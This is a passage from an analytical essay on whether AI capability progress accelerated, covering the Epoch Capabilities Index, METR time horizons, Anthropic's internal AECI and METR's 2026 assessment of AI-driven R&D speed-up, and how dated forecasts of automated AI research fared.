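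Non-reasoning models sped up too. In the September scores, their record rose by only 0.3 points in the fifty weeks between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Some of this difference may come from a lucky score for GPT-4. Even so, Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for these models is an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one. Better data or more reinforcement learning could have improved both reasoning and non-reasoning models before any model wrote out long reasoning. That would also explain why the ECI's estimated break, in April 2024, comes before the first reasoning models.

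AI systems speeding up their own development probably didn't cause the acceleration. Matheus Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, points out that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before coding tools began to help researchers much. He suspects the acceleration is temporary because the new methods started from a low base, an argument also made about METR's trend.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) develops a similar idea into a forecast. It models METR's horizons with a base component and a reasoning component, each following an S-curve. In the fitted version, growth in the base component starts to slow just after the first reasoning model, and growth in the reasoning component is about to slow too. The model fits past horizons more closely than METR's exponential, but it has more parameters, and the comparison used only the data it was fitted to.

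Its forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The plateau had not appeared by November 2026, when METR still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the ECI had just reached a new record. Epoch AI's test could not have favoured such a plateau, because none of its eight curves gradually levels off.

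Epoch AI also warns against applying the result to AI in general. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Laboratories have worked to improve AI's abilities in these areas, where a program can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much, or at all.

### Stretching the axis

All these comparisons depend on the units of the measure. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (August 2026) argued that no measure of AI has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but weak evidence of how much better.

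Suppose two scales rank every model identically, but the second counts each point above 120 on the first scale twice.

| Year | First scale | Gain | Second scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| 3 | 130 | 10 | 140 | 20 |
| 4 | 140 | 10 | 160 | 20 |

Progress is steady on the first scale, but its speed doubles on the second. Someone who started with the second scale could remove the bend just as easily by switching to the first.

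The choice of scale affects a short forecast less than it affects what the break means. A forecaster who uses the second scale and notices the bend predicts 180 for year 5. That equals 150 on the first scale, which is what the other forecaster predicts, even though they disagree about whether AI sped up. If the forecaster using the second scale instead fits one line to all five points, the prediction is 171, or 145.5 on the first scale.

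The curve assumed to link ability and benchmark score determines the size of the gaps in the ECI. On the usual S-curve, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent as two. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, which fitted the scores about as well, explaining 86.8 per cent of the variation compared with 86.4 for the S-curve. He is less worried about switching between these curves than about the assumption, described earlier, that every benchmark has the same shape of curve.

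Lizka Vaintrob had raised a similar problem with single benchmarks in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026). If a model suddenly solves 60 more of the 300 problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems require. Vaintrob is more comfortable with METR's time horizons, because hours are a natural unit.

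In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. Lewis suggests that people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them, so the logarithm of the horizon may be a better measure of ability than the horizon itself.

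### One artefact in two measures

Agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons makes the 2024 break more convincing only if the two measures don't share a flaw, and Lewis thinks they might. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, most of them in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He estimates that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The ECI may therefore have shifted towards the strengths of reasoning models just as those models arrived.

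METR's tasks also combine two kinds. The easiest quarter are single software actions, and most of the rest take many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting ten steps right in a row rises from 35 to 60 per cent. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a speed-up once the long tasks begin to affect the trend. Lewis finds that the trend steepens at about the time models have mastered the easiest quarter.

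The idea also fits Epoch AI's other two measures. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with no such join, showed no acceleration. The mathematics index, which has only one component from before 2024, appears to bend less than the ECI. But Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may simply be better at separating stronger models from weaker ones, which the ECI's formula already allows for. Older benchmarks may also seem worse at this only because most of the models tested are too strong for them.

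### The replies

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay, which has the full title *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. Another pointed out that temperature was not simple either. Thermometers based on different physical effects can each seem to have even steps and still agree only at the two points used to calibrate them. Engineers work with imperfect scales by choosing an outcome they care about, building a model that predicts it, and checking the model constantly. A third commenter was fairly sure that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units, because steady gains on one correspond to steady doublings on the other.

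In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the essay, a reader argued that taking the logarithm of the horizon solves the problem because it produces straight lines. Lewis replied that a logarithmic axis makes the graph easier to read but doesn't show whether ability follows the hours or their logarithm. Another reader thought the ECI's correlation of 0.85 with METR's horizons partly supported the index. Lewis accepted this as evidence about which models are better, but not about the size of the gaps between them. By his figures, the ECI also has a correlation of about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models, which contains no information about gaps, so a high correlation is weak evidence about whether a bend is real.

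Others on LessWrong preferred to treat ability as having many dimensions and ask whether any had failed to improve. One gave the example of writing, where grammar and vocabulary have improved but, in this reader's view, the prose has not.

The most useful suggestion for testing the 2024 break was to score each model using only benchmarks that existed before its release, so that new tests designed around reasoning models could not inflate those models' scores. Lewis expects the acceleration to shrink only slightly under this test. He had not tried refitting the index on subsets of benchmarks when he wrote the essay, and he cautions that with less data, even a real acceleration might be undetectable amid the noise.

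## Anthropic's models in 2026: one outlier or a faster trend?

The public indices pool every developer's models, so a change at one company can disappear in them or look like a change across the whole field. Anthropic also keeps a separate series for its own models. In April 2026, one model scored far above the trend in that series, and the evidence needed to interpret the result became available seven months later.

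### The slope ratio

The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It mixes public benchmarks with Anthropic's own, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's. The writer Benjamin Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks than the ECI. In agentic tasks, a model works through many steps by itself.

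Anthropic publishes AECI results in system cards, the test reports that accompany its models. To look for an acceleration, it takes the models that set a company record, fits one line segment on each side of a chosen date, and divides the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means no change. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes two versions of this ratio from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public.

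| Break placed at | Earlier growth (points a year) | Later growth (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by a little over two months more than doubles the ratio. Suppose the newest model is s points above the old line, the old line rises b points a year, and the break came T years before the newest model. If the later segment runs straight from the old line to that model, then

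slope ratio = 1 + s/(b·T)

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave figures for s and b in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year (s), and Mythos Preview stood about 5.8 points above it (b). These figures give a ratio of 3.6 if the break came two months before Mythos Preview, 2.1 if it came four and a half months before and 1.4 if it came a year before. Anthropic's own fits differ somewhat because they also have to pass near the models in between. When only one model is above the line, the ratio depends mostly on how recently the analyst placed the break.

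The ratio becomes more useful with time. It falls towards 1 as T increases if the surplus never grows, but if the slope has changed, the surplus grows with T and keeps the ratio from falling towards 1.

Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, which is less than a month of progress, compared with five months for Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged this to be within the error bars of the historical trend. But Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it was left out of the slope ratio, which uses only record scores and therefore cannot fall because of a disappointing release. Still, Opus 4.7's score was not clear evidence against a faster trend, because Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier of larger models.

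### Four readings of one point

Noise alone was unlikely to explain the whole 5.8-point surplus, because record-setting reasoning models on the public index stay much closer to their trend line. Some of the surplus may have come from the choice of benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* compared Mythos Preview with public models on shared tests and found it a month or two ahead of trend on average. Its best result was about three months ahead, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but the model may have memorised some of the answers.

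Anthropic could also have been catching up. When outside analysts converted the AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos Preview was roughly on trend for the industry. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that both comparisons use the same scores from Anthropic. The results differ because one comparison uses Anthropic's own trend and the other uses the industry's. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and Google, so a model that only caught up with the industry would be well above Anthropic's own trend.

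Another possible explanation was an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Todd inferred that it was about five times larger. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed that it took around 10²⁷ operations to train. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 1.7×10²⁷ operations by April 2026, so a run of the size Greenblatt guessed was ordinary for the industry but could still have been a leap for Anthropic. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that a company that adds a larger tier of models gets a one-time gain and then continues to grow at the old pace.

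The remaining possibility was that the trend had become steeper. Models might have learned general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would carry over from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take months. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Anthropic rejected the second explanation for Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and attributed those gains to human research, done when only weaker models were available. It also said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue. Todd thought the most plausible explanation was a fluke or a large training run, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also treats the jump as a likely outlier.

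These readings make different predictions for October 2026, half a year later:

| Reading in April | Expected surplus over the old line in October (AECI points) |
|---|---|
| Noise | 0 |
| Catching up | About 6 |
| One unusually large training run | About 6, or less if compute returns to trend |
| New slope, 28.8 points a year instead of 15.5 | About 12 |

### Todd's five indicators

Todd listed five things to watch over the following three months. One was whether Mythos Preview could complete six-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time on METR's benchmark, which would have been six months of progress in two months. He expected its 50 per cent horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, to be about 40 hours and off the benchmark's scale. It was off the scale, because METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

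Todd also asked whether the next one or two big releases would beat the trend on the ECI. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored within about two points of Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models. The record score of 174 in November was six points above that line, so the trend was clearly beaten, but after Todd's three-month window.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and Todd wondered whether Anthropic could keep up that pace once it was as large as OpenAI. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, 12 times that of a year earlier. But revenue grew 47 per cent from the previous quarter, down from 144 per cent. Four quarters of 47 per cent growth would multiply revenue by 4.7, much closer to OpenAI's old rate than to Anthropic's.

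Compute prices had risen 30 per cent in four months, after years of falling by about 30 per cent a year. Anthropic later blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. This explanation fits with prices staying high but doesn't show whether they kept rising.

The last indicator was better estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' productivity. Anthropic's April figure was fourfold, the geometric mean of 130 answers to an opt-in Slack poll. Staff chose from fixed options, and the question's example, an uplift of 1.25, may have influenced them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the wording and say how long people spent answering. Greenblatt's own estimate was about 1.6. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report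 for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

The next estimate was based on code output rather than opinions. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that this implied an uplift of more than twofold from coding agents alone, assuming each line was as useful and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model were reporting a twelvefold uplift by October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Todd had already warned about such self-reported figures, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

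### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and measures of algorithmic efficiency, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic for the analysis.

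The assessment gives two separate estimates. From the AECI scores, METR calculated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also made a broader judgement using non-public evidence. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

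The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than it should be. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment. METR placed each on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that the ratio was about 1.7 in an earlier system card and rose to 1.9 with the recent internal models. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a step up at Mythos Preview with no change in slope, but the internal models made that argument much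 harder to defend.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a mixture of a jump at Mythos and later growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well.

| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same method, models from all developers | 1.4 |
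| dprkay, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

By a rough calculation, the jump alone is too small to explain the faster rise. On METR's graph, Anthropic's scores have risen by 29 points a year since October 2025, so a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before that. After one year at the faster rate, scores should be about 14 points above their old path. Mythos Preview's surplus of 5.8 points is less than half of that, although Anthropic may have rescaled the AECI since April. Of the four readings, only a new slope predicted a surplus as large as 14 points.

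A random walk with constant drift is harder to rule out. There is no comparable estimate of yearly noise for the AECI, but the yearly gains on the public index suggested a standard deviation of 2.7 to 4.2 points. If the AECI is equally noisy, a surplus of 14 points is 2.6 to 4 standard errors from zero, after allowing for the uncertainty in an earlier growth rate estimated from only 19 months. That is strong evidence against constant drift if the noise estimates are right, but each estimate comes from just four yearly gains, and the October 2025 date for the break was chosen by looking at the same scores.

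The size of the speed-up depends on the baseline as much as on recent growth. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If 18 points a year would have been more typical, the current growth of 29 points is only 1.6 times as fast. The lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers could be a sign that Anthropic's earlier progress was slow. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

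The AECI also measures work that a program or a fixed set of criteria can grade. Some of its benchmarks are nearly saturated, so the newest scores depend on fewer and fewer tasks. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI suggests that progress on messier tasks may be slower. But METR notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects.

### Compute, training methods or AI

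METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest explanation for the acceleration, did not cause it. METR had Anthropic's internal compute figures, which outsiders lacked in April. A large training run could still explain the jump at Mythos Preview, because a single run can be large without compute growing faster over the year.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress has doubled, AI would be adding about 0.8 times the old rate and other factors about 0.2 times. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

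Anthropic's speed-up may instead be the delayed effect of a change in training. A November post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the public ECI by company. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was largely OpenAI's and coincided with its first reasoning models. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's acceleration.

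METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. If better training methods had already raised the slope by then and still contribute to it, they should explain much of today's higher slope. For AI's share to reach 80 per cent, either the gains from those methods must have faded as AI's contribution grew, or total growth must have kept rising through the year. METR says some growth rates have risen further recently. Anthropic redacted most of the details that would show which explanation is right.

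### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

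Outsiders can therefore examine the AECI analysis but have to take the 80 per cent figure on trust. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's public statements had already been more confident than its private ones. In its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July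 was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

### How a higher level can raise the slope

AI capability has a reason to speed up as it rises, because better models help to build their successors. Most of the series in earlier sections have no such feedback. Cheaper milk, for example, does not make dairy research faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the stages of this process at the company. Until 2023 people wrote the company's code themselves, and later they copied short snippets from chatbots. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a possible last stage, Claude would improve itself without people.

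Faster researchers do not produce progress at the same rate, because experiments still have to wait for chips. A simple way to express this is

progress multiplier = (uplift)^ε

where a smaller ε means that compute and other inputs hold research back more. In April Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift about ten times the fourfold figure from its poll, which implies an ε of 0.19. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold uplift would multiply progress by 1.75, which implies 0.40.

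| Uplift | Progress multiplier, ε = 0.19 | Progress multiplier, ε = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 (Anthropic's April poll) | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| 12 (October polls) | 1.6 | 2.7 |

METR's overall estimate of about two lies between the last two figures, but this is only a loose check because METR gives the October polls little weight.

Now let the multiplier depend on capability. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year at first, and every 30 points gained doubles the speed of research. That is roughly what Anthropic's past year would imply if AI had caused the whole acceleration. If y is the number of points gained so far, then

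growth = 15 × 2^(y/30) points a year

If the company gets a one-time gain of 6 points, perhaps from a single large training run, its growth immediately rises from 15 to 17 points a year. It is then 9.6 points ahead of where it would have been without the gain after one year, and 24 points ahead after two. An ordinary level shift would have kept the lead at 6 points. With this kind of feedback, an outlier can cause a new slope, so the choice between the two in April was partly a false one.

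The feedback can also be too weak to speed up growth. If every 30 points also made further improvements twice as hard to find, the two effects would cancel and growth would stay at 15 points a year. Shortages of compute or data could have the same result. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

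The effect also takes time to appear, because people have to use a model before it can speed up their work. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its return to the old trend was weak evidence against feedback.

If a change in training methods caused the acceleration, the slope should settle at a new constant value, whereas feedback should make it keep rising. Suppose growth is now 30 points a year. After six months, the feedback equation gives a score only about 3 points higher than steady growth does, hardly more than models ordinarily scatter around a trend line. After a year, the difference is 21 points.

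## Forecasts made from the time-horizon trend, and how they fared

Dated forecasts, like the ECI records of 2026, can test the rival models against later data. Around the start of 2026, three forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizon. One assumed that growth would return to its old slope, another that it would keep a fixed slope, and the third that the slope would keep rising.

### A return to the old pace

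The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, published shortly after METR changed its tasks in January 2026, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. It predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

The post predicted that a temporary change of slope would leave a permanent level shift. Two years of 3.5-month doublings make 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old pace, so horizons would stay about ten times longer than the old trend implied, even after growth returned to the old slope.

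A reader thought the slowdown had already begun, because the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time had risen only from 20 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 32 minutes for the best model that November. That is a rate of one doubling about every ten months. But Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is twelve times o3's figure a year earlier, or a doubling every 3.3 months, although METR had changed some of the tasks in between.

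### A fixed slope, revised within weeks

On 14 January Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of 2026. She gave a 20 per cent chance that it would be below 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above roughly 40. The best model then was Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra went a little higher in case growth had sped up. Her median implies a doubling every 5.7 months.

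Then METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours. Extending her January slope from the new reading would have given 45 hours. The rest of the increase came from a steeper slope, equivalent to a doubling every 3.5 months. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, and she also had other evidence. Agents had completed some precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

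### Doublings that get shorter

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published its forecasting model around the turn of the year. The model ties the time horizon to effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. Each doubling of the horizon requires g times as much growth in effective compute, on a log scale, as the doubling before it. If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the same factor applies to time:

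time for the n-th doubling = T·g^(n−1)

time for the first n doublings = T·(1 − g^n)/(1 − g)

T is the length of the first doubling. If g is 1, every doubling takes T months and growth is exponential. If g is less than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite after T/(1 − g) months.

The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, with a T of 4 months and an illustrative g of 0.9.

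| Doubling | Length (months) | Months elapsed | Horizon (hours) | Horizon with a fixed 4-month doubling (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 48 | 45 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 10.8 | 96 | 78 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 16.4 | 384 | 205 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 12,288 | 1,100 |

After almost a year, the two paths differ by about a fifth, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. After 26 months, they differ by a factor of eleven. With these values, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

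The group used the model to forecast when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered its estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast and to 4.5 in Eli Lifland's. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80 per cent time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

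An older forecast of this kind predicted faster progress than occurred. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon that August was only 25 minutes. Mythos Preview reached four hours about three months later than the curve predicted.

### Scores in November 2026

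Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours on 20 November. The table shows what each forecast implies for that day. The AI Futures Project rows use the simplified formula above, again with g = 0.9, so they only approximate the full model.

| Forecast | Starting point | Doubling time (months) | Implied horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | Opus 4.5 | 7 | 17 |
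| Cotra, January | Opus 4.5 | 5.7 | 20 |
| AI Futures Project, original | Opus 4.5 | 5.5, shrinking | 26 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, slowing through 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 3.5, rising to 7 | 35 |
| Recent trend, no slowdown | Opus 4.5 | 3.5 | 55 |
| AI Futures Project, April (Kokotajlo) | Opus 4.6 | 4, shrinking | 71 |
| Cotra, revised | Opus 4.6 | 3.5 | 77 |
| Measured | – | – | 27 |

All three original forecasts were within about a third of the measured value, so the result can't show which process is right. Both revisions were more than two and a half times too high.

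METR's measured doubling time of 3.6 months suggests the opposite, since it is close to the rates in the revised forecasts and much faster than the 5.7 months in Cotra's original. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the tasks changed. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November is a doubling every eight months, but the two figures come from different task sets. In March, METR (2026) warned that uncertainty about task lengths was probably inflating the horizons of the best models. It roughly estimated that a correction would lower them by 30 per cent, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 60 per cent lower, or 4.8 hours, the doubling time since then is 3.8 months.

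Another measure suggests that growth didn't slow in 2026. In January Cotra predicted that the ECI record would reach 169 by the end of the year, by extending growth of 15.5 points a year from a record of 154. The record reached 174 in November, and revisions to the scale are probably too small to hide a slowdown.

The predicted slowdown could still come in 2027. Cotra's forecasts run to 31 December, when a 3.6-month doubling time would put the record at about 35 hours. That is within her original range and well short of 100 hours.

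*METR Time Horizons* was further off about the effects of long horizons. It suggested that AI might double the speed of companies' research once models reached six-month horizons (about 1,000 working hours) in early 2028. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI. Anthropic's internal models were stronger than its public ones, but their horizons were probably nowhere near 1,000 hours.

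### When the errors share a sign

A forecaster whose predictions keep coming out too low can raise the level of the trend line, make it steeper, or question the measure. One way to choose is to forecast one step ahead at a time, starting from the latest value. If the level has shifted, one forecast misses by a lot and the next ones are about right. If the slope has changed, the forecasts keep missing by a similar amount. If the measure is at fault, the errors should shrink or change sign when the forecaster switches to other tasks or another index.

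Re-anchoring on a noisy reading can make a forecast worse. Cotra's January path implied about 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6, so the reading of 12 was 0.27 log units too high for it. METR's 95 per cent interval for that reading ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.28. Suppose the forecast itself had a standard error of 0.19, combining the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon (0.16) with ordinary variation between models (0.1). The best weight for the new reading is then

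0.19² / (0.19² + 0.28²) = 0.32

A forecaster should therefore have moved about a third of the way towards the new reading, to 7.9 hours. With the January slope, that raises the year-end forecast from 24 hours to 29. The calculation is rough because the interval is lopsided, but it shows how little one imprecise reading should move a forecast. The reading is even weaker evidence about the slope.

The AI Futures Project had better grounds for raising the slope because it used several new models as well as the revised tasks. METR's later estimate of 3.6 months supports that decision. The project's forecast for November was too high mainly because it started from 12 hours.

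By August the group also distrusted the time-horizon measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how fast doubling times should shrink. The group now preferred to extrapolate the uplift that AI gives software engineers. This method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, because an uplift of 1 means no help. An uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5.

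The next surprise was in the same direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, was February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date was later, because this ruled out many of the fastest paths. Simpler extrapolations ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All members of the group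 now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

Selecting the futures that match what happened keeps the model and changes only its settings. But the model gave this outcome less than a 4 per cent chance, which is also evidence against the model itself. If a rival model had given the same outcome a 40 per cent chance, the result would favour the rival by at least ten to one. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and their 2027 dates remain untested.

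Other forecasters had also expected less. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These errors are not independent, because the forecasters read one another's work and were all responding to the same study. Cotra's longer record is also mixed, since her forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark.

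Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were making updates they should have made months earlier, and that some were now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

### Task lengths in real work

Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google is the main reason to distrust the measure itself. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons more than 30 times longer than the 80 per cent horizons he found there, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times too long. An expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose speed METR measures, which would explain much of the gap but not all of it.

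A constant thirtyfold gap would only push the forecast dates back by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew slowly between June and October.

The choice of 80 per cent matters a lot here. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve through the middle of each range gives these rough horizons:

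| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80 per cent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In the same data, the 50 per cent horizon grew fairly fast while the 80 per cent horizon hardly grew, because agents improved a lot on long tasks but still failed too often on short ones. The exact doubling times are uncertain, since each curve has only two points and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. Even so, Naam's result is consistent with real progress at 50 per cent, at a pace between METR's old and new trends.

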